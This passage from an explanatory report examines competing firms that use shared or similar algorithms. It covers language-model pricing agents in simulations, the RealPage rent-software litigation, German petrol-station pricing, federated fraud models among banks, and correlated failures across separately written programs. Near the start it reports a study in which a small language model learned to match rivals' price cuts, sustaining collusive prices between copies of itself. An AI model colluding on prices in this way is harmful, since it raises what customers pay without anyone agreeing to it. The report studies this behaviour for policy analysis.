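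In the clearest demonstration, Tran and Yu trained a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, separately against two rivals. One rival always copied the model's last price. The other repeatedly undercut the model unless a costly price war stopped it. Tran and Yu then paired each trained model with a copy of itself.

| Rival in training | Price with a copy of itself | Profit relative to competition | Response to a 10% cut | Result for the seller that cuts |
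|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the last price | About $2 | 1.50 times | None | Gains |
| Repeatedly undercuts | About $2 | 1.49 times | Follows it in full | Loses |

The two pairs have nearly identical prices and profits, so a regulator with only sales records could not tell them apart. The model in the top row had learned to avoid price cuts that might be punished, but not to punish them, so either copy could have profited by cutting its price. The model in the bottom row had learned to match price cuts, so two copies could keep each other's prices up. This is a danger when competitors use the same model, even if nobody trained it to collude.

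However, the enforcement was weak. It appeared in four of nine training runs, two of them narrowly, and price cuts of up to 5% were still profitable. The model never learned to wage the price war that would have stopped its rival from undercutting it, because it almost never tried one during training.

The test can also miss punishment, because an agent might ignore a single round of low prices and respond only to repeated cuts. Investigators also need to copy the market, which is much easier in a laboratory than with a competitor's live system. Tran and Yu tested only one commercial model, GPT-5.2, at high reasoning effort in the pricing game, so newer models may punish more often.

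Keppo and colleagues argue that competition policy should measure prices, because it makes no difference to customers why a price is high. But the reason does affect the remedy. A seller stuck at $3.00 by mistake would gain from a better agent, so its owner has an incentive to fix the problem. If rivals punish every price cut, a seller that lowers its price alone loses money, and someone outside the market may have to step in.

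### High prices without threats

Banning punishment would not necessarily restore competition. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves that prices can stay high even if neither seller's algorithm contains an explicit threat and both sellers pursue their own profit.

In the model, one seller starts with a "no-regret" algorithm, which over time earns about as much as the best single price would have earned against the prices its rival actually charged. A second seller then enters and chooses its own approach.

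Suppose the product costs nothing to make, buyers will pay up to $10, and the cheaper seller gets the whole sale. The second seller picks its price at random each round, with a 60% chance of $10 and a 40% chance of $5, whatever its rival does. The learning algorithm can charge just under $5 and always sell, earning about $5 a round, or charge just under $10 and sell 60% of the time, earning about $6. It learns to charge the higher price. The second seller then makes 40% of the sales at $5 and earns $2 a round. Buyers pay about $8 on average, whereas full competition would bring the price close to zero.

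The second seller cannot be threatening anyone, because its prices never respond to its rival's. It could earn more for a while by undercutting the $10 price every round, but the learning algorithm would then lower its own prices, and both sellers would end up earning almost nothing. The algorithm would only be moving towards the prices that would have earned it the most, as any competent pricing software would, though some economists might call that response a punishment.

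Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that both sellers can earn a share of the monopoly revenue in this way. The proof guarantees only a small share, but their numerical calculations put prices at 74% of the monopoly level or more. They also show that the arrangement can be an equilibrium, in which neither seller would gain by switching to another algorithm.

For this, the learning algorithm has to meet a stricter standard, no swap regret. It must earn about as much as it would have if, every time it used a given price, it had instead used the best single replacement for that price. Other researchers have proposed this standard as a test of whether an algorithm competes fairly, because prices fall to the competitive level when both sellers meet it. If only one seller does, prices can stay close to the monopoly level, so a regulator would have to check every seller's algorithm.

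## Pricing software used by competing landlords and petrol stations

Two cases show different ways pricing software may weaken competition. In the United States, competing landlords gave private data to one supplier, RealPage, whose software recommended rents to them all. In Germany, petrol stations appear to have adopted pricing software separately, and their profit margins rose where all the local competitors had adopted it. Neither case involved language-model agents. Tenants and drivers actually paid these prices, but researchers cannot calculate the competitive price exactly, as they can in a simulated market.

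### How RealPage's software recommends a rent

RealPage is the largest US supplier of commercial software for setting apartment rents. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), which accompanied the proposed settlement of its lawsuit against the company, describes how the software used landlords' data. In RealPage's newest product, AI Revenue Management, the process had four steps:

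1. **Collecting data.** Landlords run their buildings with software that records rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy. RealPage drew on these records, which landlords supplied daily.
2. **Training models.** RealPage used the data to train three models. One predicts how likely a prospective tenant is to apply for an apartment, and the other two predict whether a current tenant will renew.
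3. **Calculating a rent.** The software combined these predictions with data about the building and its competitors, including private data, and recommended a rent for each floor plan.
4. **Setting the rent.** The landlord accepted or rejected the recommendation, or let the software accept it automatically. New leases then became part of the data.

Landlords did not have to see one another's leases for those leases to influence their rents.

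The software also had "guardrails", which could override the models. According to the government's complaint, the software used competitors' private data to set a floor and a ceiling for each rent. It never recommended a rent below the floor but could recommend one above the ceiling.

Suppose the floor is $1,800 and the ceiling is $2,200, and the models calculate a rent of $1,700 in a slow month and $2,300 in a busy one. If the software raises the $1,700 to the floor but does not lower the $2,300 to the ceiling, the recommended rents average $2,050, compared with $2,000 for the models' original figures.

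### The government's case and RealPage's defence

The Justice Department and several states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six large property managers in January 2025. The plaintiffs relied mainly on Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements that restrain trade. They argued that landlords had unlawfully agreed to share private data for use in one another's pricing. They also argued that landlords had agreed with RealPage to use software they knew would align their rents. Neither argument required landlords to have agreed on a particular rent.

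The government argues that landlords compete harder when they set rents without their rivals' private data. For example, a landlord with many empty apartments might offer new tenants a free month. Rivals may not notice this discount in advertised rents, but it can appear in lease data. In the previous section's formula, collusion requires less patience when rivals are more likely to detect a price cut, so pooled lease data could make high rents easier to sustain. The government did not have to prove that the software punished price cuts.

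The complaint also accused RealPage of monopolising the market for rent-setting software. Other suppliers could not match its store of private data unless they made similar agreements with landlords.

Tenants can escape high rents if enough other landlords set rents independently, so the software's share of the local market matters. North Carolina's attorney general alleged that landlords used RealPage to price about a third of one- and two-bedroom apartments in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas, according to WSOC-TV.

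RealPage denies wrongdoing. Its lawyer said the settlement approved the company's changes to its products, according to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*. RealPage has also argued that landlords are free to reject its recommendations and that its software reduces vacancies.

Shared pricing software could match supply and demand better. A manager who reviews rents once a season may leave apartments empty for months after demand falls, while software can recommend a cut the next day. Data from many buildings can also improve the software's forecasts, especially for a new building with no rental history.

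But a product that improves forecasts can also weaken competition. Harrington (2020), in *Third Party Pricing Algorithms and the Intensity of Competition*, modelled an outside developer that sells companies an algorithm for adjusting prices to changes in demand. In the model, competition weakened even when only one company in the market adopted the algorithm, and weakened further as more did. This result is theoretical and does not measure actual rents. The efficiency argument also cannot justify the alleged price floor, which would have stopped the software from recommending lower rents when demand was weak.

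### What the settlement changes

The settlement limits RealPage's use of competitors' private data but lets the company keep selling to competing landlords. Its main terms are:

| Part of the software | Rule under the settlement |
|---|---|
| Calculating a rent | No private data from other owners' buildings, with narrow exceptions |
| Training models | Private data must be at least 12 months old and not from an active lease |
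| Location | Existing models may distinguish between states but not smaller areas; new models may not distinguish between places within the country |
| Floors and ceilings | Rents may go below the floor by the same percentage as above the ceiling, and each landlord sets the limit |
| Automatic acceptance | Each landlord must be able to choose its own settings |
| Overriding a recommendation | RealPage may not prevent this or reward landlords for accepting |

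In the earlier example, a landlord that allows rents to rise 5% above the $2,200 ceiling, to $2,310, must also allow them to fall 5% below the $1,800 floor, to $1,710. The software could then recommend the $1,700 apartment at $1,710 instead of $1,800.

One exception covers buildings with less than two years of data. If the owner has no comparable building, RealPage may use another owner's data, but only from a different metropolitan area, and it may not give the same data to competing owners in one area. The exception lets small landlords keep some of the benefit of pooled data while making it harder for neighboring landlords to set rents from the same private information.

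RealPage also has to stop hosting discussions of pricing strategy among landlords. A monitor will check its compliance for three years, with a possible extension of 18 months, and the government may inspect the code. The judgment lasts seven years, although the government can end it after four.

The settlement still allows neighboring landlords to use the same models with public data such as advertised rents. Lee Hepner, a lawyer, told Common Dreams the settlement was "lipstick on a pig." The publication also quoted the objection that fixing prices with public data is still price fixing. Whether rents will fall depends on how much of the problem came from private data and how much from competitors using the same software.

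A federal judge approved the Justice Department's settlement with RealPage in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage admitted no wrongdoing and, according to Rico (2025), paid the federal government no damages. North Carolina's own case was still active at the time.

Renters had sued separately. In October 2026 a court in Tennessee approved nearly $360 million in settlements with RealPage and landlords, according to Strupp's *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (2026). The settlements cover people who rented in buildings licensed for RealPage's software at any time between October 18, 2018 and November 21, 2025. The official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, states that the defendants deny the allegations and that the court did not decide who was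 right.

Landlords have settled with the federal government too. Greystar, which manages more than 820,000 rental units, has a court-approved settlement, according to Courthouse News. The Department of Justice's July *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) for Willow Bridge would bar the landlord from agreeing with a competitor to use a particular product, but would let it use any software that meets the terms of the RealPage judgment. The government proposed a settlement with Pinnacle in September, and the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) for that case still describes claims against other landlords.

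These settlements change what companies may do, but no trial has established whether the software raised rents or whether using it amounted to an unlawful agreement.

### Petrol stations and public prices

Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change to a government database in real time so that drivers can find cheap fuel. Competitors can monitor the same prices, so stations did not need a supplier to collect rivals' private data.

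Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used this database in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* to study how stations' margins changed after pricing software became widely available in 2017. A station's margin is the difference between its price and the wholesale price.

They could not see which stations had adopted the software, so they looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), describe the four signs in an article with the same title:

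- how many times a day the station changed its price
- how quickly it responded to competitors
- how strongly it responded to changes in the price of crude oil
- how strongly it responded to local weather

For each sign, a statistical test picked the week with the sharpest change. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of these weeks fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this standard. Most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when suppliers were advertising the software widely. This timing makes the method more believable.

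Stations that adopted the software might have earned more for other reasons, such as better managers. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software to predict whether an individual station would adopt it. A brand's head office can pay for software or train staff, and its decision should not depend on who manages one station. The method fails if the head office simultaneously changed something else that affected margins, such as its pricing policy.

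With this method, adoption raised margins by about 15% on average, according to Clark and Ershov. An earlier draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), shows how the effect depended on local competition:

| Local market | Change in average margin |
|---|---|
| Adopting station with no competitor in its postcode | No statistically significant change |
| Adopting station with competitors in its postcode | Up 0.9 cents a litre |
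| Two stations, one of which adopts | No change |
| Two stations, both of which adopt | Up 3.2 cents a litre, or about 38% |

The last two rows compare markets with similar ones where neither station adopted the software. When both stations adopted it, their prices rose by an average of 4 cents a litre, or €2 on a 50-litre tank.

Accounts of the study differ on the size of this effect. In the first version, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) reported that margins rose 28% when both stations in a two-station market adopted the software. Clark and Ershov, summarising the version accepted for publication, reported a rise of almost 40% in markets with two or three stations. The announcement of Ershov's 2024 talk for the Marketing Science Institute (2024) gave 30% for the same kind of market. The published study confirms that margins in these small markets rose only if every station adopted.

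### Why margins rose

The software seems to have raised margins by changing how competing stations responded to one another. If it had raised them only by predicting demand or wholesale costs better, margins should also have risen at stations without competitors. Average margins at those stations did not rise, and their highest prices fell, so drivers there may even have gained.

The timing also fits tacit collusion. In the 2021 draft, Assad and colleagues found that margins began to rise only about a year after both stations in a market had adopted the software. Around then, a station became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut by immediately cutting its own price, but no more likely to follow a price rise. A station that expects its rival to match every cut has little to gain from cutting first. The delay suggests the software took time to learn this.

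But the same pattern can arise without collusion. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) shows that simple algorithms that respond to rivals' prices can raise prices even when each company is competing as well as it can. The comparison with isolated stations cannot rule out this explanation, because this effect also requires a rival. Tran and Yu could test for punishment by changing one price in a copy of a simulated market, but researchers cannot rerun a week in a real town to do the same.

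The study also does not show whether competitors used the same software. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations adopted software from one supplier, a2i Systems. Some stations that seem to have adopted software separately may therefore have shared a supplier, as the landlords did. Clark and Ershov propose a census of pricing software to find out. Until then, we cannot tell from the German results whether competition would have weakened less if competitors had used different algorithms.

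The petrol findings show that the effect can appear outside a laboratory and that competitors may not need private data to produce it. This gives reason to doubt that the RealPage settlement's limits on private data will be enough. Apartments and petrol differ greatly, though, since a driver can compare prices every week and a tenant usually signs a lease for a year.

### What competition law prohibits

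Competition law treats a price agreement the same way whether people or software carry it out. If two petrol stations agree on a price and program their software to charge it, existing law covers that agreement.

If each station buys its own software and the two programs learn to keep prices high, there may be no agreement to prosecute. Clark and Ershov conclude that adopting pricing software independently is lawful in most countries, even if prices rise. They also stress that they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive conduct by the fuel brands or software companies in the study.

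A shared supplier falls between these cases. In a "hub-and-spoke" arrangement, competitors coordinate through a company that deals with each of them, even if they never speak to one another. It is hard to say whether buying the same software is enough to show that they agreed to coordinate.

In August 2025, a US appeals court upheld the dismissal of *Gibson v. Cendyn*, a case about Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing software. The court held that the hotels' separate agreements with the supplier did not restrain trade merely because they all used its software. The hotels could ignore the software's recommendations, and the guests who sued did not argue on appeal that it shared one hotel's confidential data with another. The RealPage case was different because the government alleged that landlords pooled private data and knew that the software would align their rents.

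Two states passed laws in 2025 that cover more of this middle ground. California's took effect on January 1, 2026, and applies to pricing software that two or more parties use and that relies on competitors' data, whether public or private. It bans using such software as part of an agreement to restrain trade, as well as pressuring others to adopt the software's recommended prices. It also makes it harder for defendants to get a lawsuit dismissed early. Independent use of common software is not automatically illegal.

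New York's law applies only to housing but is stricter. Since December 15, 2025, it has prohibited landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents with software that collects data from several landlords and uses it to recommend rents. The law treats this use as an unlawful agreement, so nobody has to prove that the landlords agreed with one another.

European advisers were more cautious. Clark and Ershov quote a British expert panel from 2019, which thought the law might have to change if further evidence showed algorithms coordinating prices on their own. Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, also wanted more evidence in 2018. It suggested that, if algorithms were found to encourage collusion, companies accused of illegal conduct should have to prove that their algorithms had not contributed to it, and liability should extend to software suppliers. The petrol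 study appeared after both reports and provides some of the evidence the advisers wanted, but it cannot prove collusion.

Some economists would ban particular pricing rules instead of looking for an agreement. Clark and Ershov argue that this is more practical for software than for people, because investigators can read the rules in the code. That works for a fixed instruction to match every price cut, but a trained model may have learned such a rule even though it appears nowhere in the code. Regulators could instead test software in a simulated market before companies use it. The German results suggest they should test rivals' programs together, since a station's software had no measurable effect on margins in a two-station market until its competitor adopted software too.

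## Banks that train a fraud model together

Competing banks can have a better reason to pool private data than competing landlords, whose pooling risked raising tenants' rents. Criminals move stolen money through several banks, and each bank sees only part of the route. Banks have therefore tested ways to train a fraud model together without showing one another their customers' records.

Suppose a thief tricks a customer of Bank A into paying $9,000 into an account at Bank B. The account belongs to a money mule, someone who passes on stolen money, knowingly or not.

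| Time | Transfer | What it might look like |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The victim at A pays $9,000 to the mule at B | A deposit for building work |
| 10:40 | The mule pays $4,400 and $4,300 to two accounts at C | A used car and a repaid loan |
| 11:30 | The accounts at C pay $4,200 and $4,100 to one account at A | Two relatives helping with a house purchase |

None of the five transfers is unusual alone, but together they show $9,000 splitting up, shrinking slightly at every stop and recombining within 90 minutes. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, built patterns like this into the test data for its *Project Aurora* (2023).

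Banks could pool their transfer records so that software can follow money from account to account. Or they could keep the records private and share only what their models have learned. Bank B might then learn from other banks' cases that an account is suspicious if it empties soon after a large deposit. But B could not see that the two accounts at Bank C later paid the same person.

### Federated learning, step by step

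Federated learning trains one model across several owners who keep their raw data. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed it at Google for data on people's phones. With banks in place of phones, a round has five steps:

1. **Sending out the model.** A central server sends every bank the same starting model.
2. **Local training.** Each bank trains its copy on its own transactions, including past cases that it has confirmed as fraud.
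3. **Returning updates.** Each bank sends back its changed model, but no transactions.
4. **Averaging.** The server averages the models, giving more weight to banks with more data.
5. **Sharing the result.** The server sends the averaged model to every bank, and the next round begins.

A model's behavior depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. For each parameter, the server calculates

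*w* = (*n*₁/*n*) × *w*₁ + (*n*₂/*n*) × *w*₂ + (*n*₃/*n*) × *w*₃ + …

Here *w*₁ is the first bank's value after local training, *n*₁ is the number of transactions it trained on, and *n* is the total for all the banks.

Imagine that one parameter controls how suspicious the model is of accounts that empty quickly. It starts the round at 0.50.

| Bank | Transactions | Share of total | Value after local training | Share × value |
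|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 million | 60% | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| B | 3 million | 30% | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| C | 1 million | 10% | 1.30 | 0.13 |

The last column adds up to 0.58, which becomes the new shared value. Bank C's cases gave a much higher value, but C is small, so they had little effect. If every bank counted equally, the new value would be 0.80.

The server needs only the total, so the banks can hide their separate contributions from it. In one method, each pair of banks agrees on a secret random number, which one bank adds and the other subtracts. Suppose A and B choose 5, A and C choose 2, and B and C choose 7:

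- A sends 0.24 + 5 + 2 = 7.24.
- B sends 0.21 − 5 + 7 = 2.21.
- C sends 0.13 − 2 − 7 = −8.87.

The secret numbers cancel, so the total is still 0.58, but the server cannot tell what any one bank contributed.

Someone who studies the finished model may still infer details of the data used to train it. Banks can reduce this risk with differential privacy, which adds random noise during training so that no single transaction has much influence on the model. The noise also makes the model less accurate.

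This kind of averaging works only if the banks' models have the same structure. A server cannot average a neural network with a decision tree, for example. Even two networks with the same structure may average badly. McMahan and colleagues got a poor result when two networks started from different random values and a good one when they started from the same values. Banks that cooperate this way therefore have less varied models.

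### How much Aurora gained from cooperation

BIS generated two months of artificial payments among 155,250 people and businesses with accounts at 29 institutions in six countries, then hid money-laundering schemes in the data. The baseline was a set of fixed rules that each institution applied to its own transactions. A false positive is a legitimate customer the system flags.

| Arrangement | Share of launderers found | Reduction in false positives |
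|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, each institution alone | Up to 25% | Baseline |
| Machine learning, each institution alone | More than twice the baseline | About 40% |
| Federated learning without pooled data | About 50% to 70% | 40% |
| National data pools | About 60% | Similar to the cross-border pool |
| National pools linked by federated learning | 70% | Over 75% |
| One cross-border pool | About 75% | 80% |

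The figure for federated learning is a range because the report gives two inconsistent values. The detailed results show slightly below 70%, but the summary gives twice the baseline, which would be about 50%.

BIS's main claim is that cooperation can find up to three times as many launderers, but this figure compares joint monitoring using machine learning with separate monitoring using rules. Machine learning more than doubled detection without any cooperation, and it reduced false positives by about as much as federated learning did. Aurora is therefore weak evidence that federated learning adds much if the banks pool no data. Pooling helped more: when BIS tested the same machine-learning models on separate and combined data, they reduced false positives by about 40% for institutions working alone and about 75% with nationally pooled data. The cross-border pool was best at revealing whole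 networks of launderers.

BIS had hoped to pool fully encrypted data and run calculations on it without decrypting it. The encrypted files were too large, so BIS encrypted only the personal details and added noise to the rest. The test was also easier than real monitoring because no data were missing and the launderers never changed their methods.

### Hertha's separate models

In *Project Hertha*, the BIS and the Bank of England used a risk score for each account from the operator of a payment system, instead of federated learning. The operator could see transfers among all the banks but knew little about their customers. Each bank used the score as one input to its own model, which learned when to rely on it.

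The data were again artificial, with 1.8 million accounts at eight banks and 308 million transactions over a year. Each system flagged the riskiest 1% of accounts. The banks alone found 44% of the illicit accounts, the operator alone found 39%, and together they found 49%. For types of scheme missing from the training data, the banks' share rose from 33% to 41% with the operator's help.

These gains are smaller than Aurora's threefold figure, but that figure includes the switch from fixed rules to machine learning. In Hertha, the banks and the operator used equivalent machine-learning models, so the improvement came from combining different information. Banks did worse when they relied only on the operator's score than when they used their own monitoring.

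### Swift and a trial with five simulated banks

Swift, which runs a messaging network for international payments, says it started its pilot with 10 institutions, including HSBC, Deutsche Bank and BNY Mellon. By the time it announced results, 13 banks had taken part. Swift (2025) reported that a federated model was twice as effective at identifying known fraud as a model trained on one institution's data. The test used ten million artificial transactions. The announcement does not give detection rates or false positives, so "twice as effective" is hard to interpret.

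In a separate experiment, banks checked information about suspicious accounts across borders in real time. Swift built the federated system with Google Cloud and other companies. PYMNTS's *Google Cloud and Swift Partner on AI Model Training* describes a central server, software at each bank, and data that stay encrypted throughout.

Staff from NVIDIA, J.P. Morgan, BNY, Royal Bank of Canada and the security company DeepTempo published fuller results from another trial in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE* (Roth, Tickoo and colleagues, 2026). They simulated five banks with 200,000 artificial transactions each. They measured performance with the F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of fraud a model catches with the share of its alerts that are correct.

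| Training method | Average F1 score |
|---|---|
| Each bank alone | 0.643 |
| Federated learning | 0.903 |
| All data in one place | 0.925 |

All three methods used the same kind of model, so the differences come from how the banks combined their data. But each bank in the trial trained on only some types of fraud and was tested on all of them, so a bank training alone was likely to do badly. Real banks have more types of fraud in common, so they would probably gain less from training together.

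In a longer run, adding noise for privacy reduced the federated model's score from 0.920 to 0.879 at a moderate setting and to 0.791 at a strict one. Roth and colleagues assumed that every bank took part honestly.

### From trials to daily use

Banks already cooperate routinely against fraud in ways that don't require them to train a model together. UK banks have shared data on fraudulent applications since 2004 through a syndicate run by the company Jaywing, according to *Fighting Fraud with Federated Learning* (2025). In 2025 Swift launched an AI-enhanced service that helps small and medium-sized institutions flag suspicious payments.

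Jointly trained models were still at the trial stage, according to their organisers' latest accounts. In September 2025, Swift was planning a second phase with real transactions. BIS's *Project Aurora* page describes a second phase that aims to run real-world trials. J.P. Morgan and BNY ran *Project AIKYA*, a proof of concept from Kinexys by J.P. Morgan. In March 2026, Roth and colleagues still recommended piloting their model on real data, alongside existing systems, before banks used it.

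Data-protection law is one obstacle. Encrypted records may still count as personal data, because anyone with the key can link them to a customer. BIS says the legal status of such data needs clarifying. Some countries also restrict sending data abroad, which makes it harder to build the cross-border pool that performed best in Aurora. Even where sharing is legal, banks should share only what they need to fight crime and use it only for that. Federated learning keeps the records at each bank, but the model updates that banks share can leak information about those records.

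Banks also have to avoid alerting a suspect to an investigation, which limits what they can tell one another or the customer. BIS lists liability for shared data and analysis among the questions any such arrangement has to settle. Until liability is settled, a cautious bank has reason to contribute little or stay out.

### Why a bank might contribute little

Good training data costs money because staff have to investigate and label cases. Suppose one more labelled case costs Bank A $1 and Bank B $2, and a better model is worth the same to both. A will keep labelling until another case is worth only $1. At that point B has no reason to spend $2, so B labels nothing and uses a model built on A's work. The group ends up with no more data than A would have produced alone.

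Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan show in *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning* (2022) that if every member gets the full model regardless of its contribution, almost none contribute. They propose giving a less accurate model to members that contribute less. *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (2025) similarly gives a member more of the others' data if its own submission is better.

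This remedy has a drawback for fraud detection. Criminals move to banks with weaker controls, so giving one bank a worse model exposes its customers to more fraud. It also gives thieves a place to send money stolen from the other banks' customers.

Payments would avoid that, but they are hard to set when members have different data. *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) shows that, without such rules, some members may free-ride while others overspend. Alkarmi, Chen and Liu (2026), in *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design*, compare two payment schemes:

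- **Reward by contribution.** Each member's reward matches its average contribution across all possible subgroups. This is fair in that sense, but it encourages members to collect too much data, and a member with unusual data may do better alone.
- **Reward by total benefit.** Members receive payment for their costs and pay for what they gain from the group. This maximises the group's total benefit, and no member does worse than it would alone, provided that nobody's data harm another member's model. But a member's reward may not match its contribution.

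### Making sabotage unprofitable

A bank could also gain if its rivals had worse models. *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues, 2023) analyses members that benefit both from their own accuracy and from their rivals' errors. Without penalties, honest cooperation breaks down, because a member gains by distorting its update even more as long as rivals give the shared result any weight.

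Suppose three banks estimate a number by averaging their updates, and an honest update from any of them would be the true value, 10. Banks A and B send 10, but Bank C sends 13, which raises the average to 11. A and B are now off by 1. C knows how much it added, so it can correct the result for itself.

Dorner and colleagues would charge each bank a penalty equal to a rate *r* times the squared distance between its update and the average, then divide that penalty equally among the other banks.

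| Bank | Update | Squared distance from 11 | Pays | Receives | Net payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | *r* | 2.5*r* | Gains 1.5*r* |
| B | 10 | 1 | *r* | 2.5*r* | Gains 1.5*r* |
| C | 13 | 4 | 4*r* | *r* | Loses 3*r* |

In the model, C's benefit from the sabotage is its rivals' average squared error, which is 1. C therefore loses overall if 3*r* is greater than 1, so any rate above one-third is enough to deter it. For *N* members, the required rate is

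*r* > 1 / [(*N* − 1)² − 1].

With 13 members, as in Swift's trial, the rate only has to exceed 1/143. In a larger group, one member's distortion moves the average less, and that member's update stands out more.

Above this rate, honesty is an equilibrium, and the expected net penalty in that equilibrium is zero. Members also prefer joining to working alone if there are at least three of them and each gives enough weight to its own error relative to its rivals' average error. With *N* members, this relative weight must be more than *N*/(*N* − 1)². The threshold is 0.75 with three members and about 0.09 with 13.

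The proof covers a single round in which members with equal amounts of data estimate an average. It assumes that members value money and accuracy on the same scale, and that they distort their updates independently, without outside knowledge of the right answer. For training over many rounds, Dorner and colleagues prove that large enough penalties can keep distortion below any chosen limit. But that proof requires a simpler kind of model than a neural network. In experiments where neural networks classified handwriting and tweets, members still profited most by adding almost no noise when penalties were large.

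They also propose a method without payments, in which the server sends a noisier result to any member whose update looks suspicious. The latest version of the paper corrects an error in the proof for this method. The method works only if members rely on the shared result to some extent, because a member that ignores it can sabotage the others without penalty.

The penalty would be harder to use in fraud detection for three reasons. First, a bank that encounters a new scam before the others may be penalized for sending an update far from the average, even though its information is especially valuable. The expected penalty is zero only if no bank knows in advance that its data are unusual. Second, noise that a bank adds to protect its customers' privacy looks the same as noise meant to harm rivals. Third, the server has to measure each update's distance from the average, but the encryption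 described earlier hides the individual updates. The banks would need a more complex system that could calculate penalties without revealing the updates.

### One mistake at every bank

A joint model can make it harder for an honest person to find another bank after one wrongly rejects them. If three banks each wrongly reject 1 in 100 honest applicants, and their mistakes are independent, all three would reject about one person in a million honest applicants. If the banks used the same model and the same information, that number could be close to 10,000. The real difference would be smaller because separate models also make some of the same mistakes, as the next section shows.

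The number of wrongly flagged customers also depends on how many accounts the banks flag. When Hertha's payment system flagged only the 500 riskiest accounts, 5% of the alerts (25 accounts) were wrong. When it flagged 10,000 accounts, it found about half of the illicit ones, but 73% of the alerts (about 7,300 accounts) were wrong.

A flag should lead to an investigation, and in Hertha's design each bank still makes its own decision. But according to Aurora's report, some banks already drop customers to reduce their exposure to financial crime, a practice called de-risking. A bank might therefore close a flagged account without proof of a crime.

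Such a mistake could spread through the shared system. Under Hertha's design, banks report what happened to flagged accounts, including any closures, so that the operator can retrain its model. If the operator treated every closure as proof of guilt, the model could learn to flag similar customers at all the banks. The operator should train on confirmed crimes and remove cases that a bank later finds to be mistaken. Otherwise, a customer who wins an appeal at one bank could still be flagged at another.

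Criminals could also exploit a shared model. They may now look for a bank with weaker controls, and a joint model would help that bank catch up. But a new method of moving money that gets past the joint model can work at every bank that relies on that model. New methods are already harder to catch. In Hertha, the banks' own models found 52% of illicit accounts in familiar types of scheme and 33% in unfamiliar ones. Neither Aurora nor the trial by Roth and colleagues tested its model against criminals who adapt to it.

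Banks can reduce both dangers by using a shared score as one input to their own models, as they did in Hertha. A bank with good evidence about a customer can then overrule the score, and a criminal who gets past the shared system still has to get past the bank's own checks. Those checks help only if they differ enough from the shared system to catch what it misses.

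## Separate AI systems that make the same mistakes

When several owners' systems judge the same danger, the value of their combined judgement depends on how often they err on the same cases.

### What a second opinion is worth

Suppose two systems each miss 10% of dangers. Both miss 1% if their misses are independent, and 10% if they always miss the same dangers. The correlation between their misses, *ρ*, shows where a pair falls between these extremes:

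share that both miss = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

Here *p* is each system's miss rate, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 for independent misses and 1 for identical ones. If each system misses 10% of dangers and the correlation is 0.6, both miss 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.064, or 6.4% of dangers. A danger that gets past the first system then has a 64% chance of getting past the second, instead of the 10% chance it would have if the misses were independent.

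Adding more systems helps less than it seems to. If every pair has the same correlation, the average of *n* equally good estimates is about as reliable as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.6, five systems are worth 5/3.4, or about 1.5 independent opinions. A hundred are worth 1.66, and no number of them can exceed 1/*ρ*, which is 1.67.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

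Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, and a computer runs all the versions and accepts the majority's answer. Airbus used a variant with two programs to control the slats and flaps on the A310, and the system disconnected if the programs disagreed. The case for the method depended on the assumption that separately written programs would fail independently.

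*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program to decide, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

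Some students made the same mistake in geometry. Three points lie on a line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and these students forgot the second case. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misstating what it involved.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents, using five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the first 200 tests. In the million-test run, at least two programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many programs drew the circle that passes through three points when they needed the smallest circle that contains them, which can be smaller. Programs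 from different agent systems often failed on exactly the same tests.

Ron and colleagues still recommend voting, because it cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. That comparison overstates the benefit of voting, because one program failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average for single programs would be 173. Of the possible groups of three, 68% never failed. The rest failed 416 times on average, about as often as a typical faulty program. Voting removed the mistakes that only one program made, but almost none of the mistakes that programs shared.

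### How often language models agree on a wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* covers three datasets. Two come from public leaderboards, run by Hugging Face and Stanford's HELM project, that test many models on the same multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, the researchers took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two models chose the same wrong answer.

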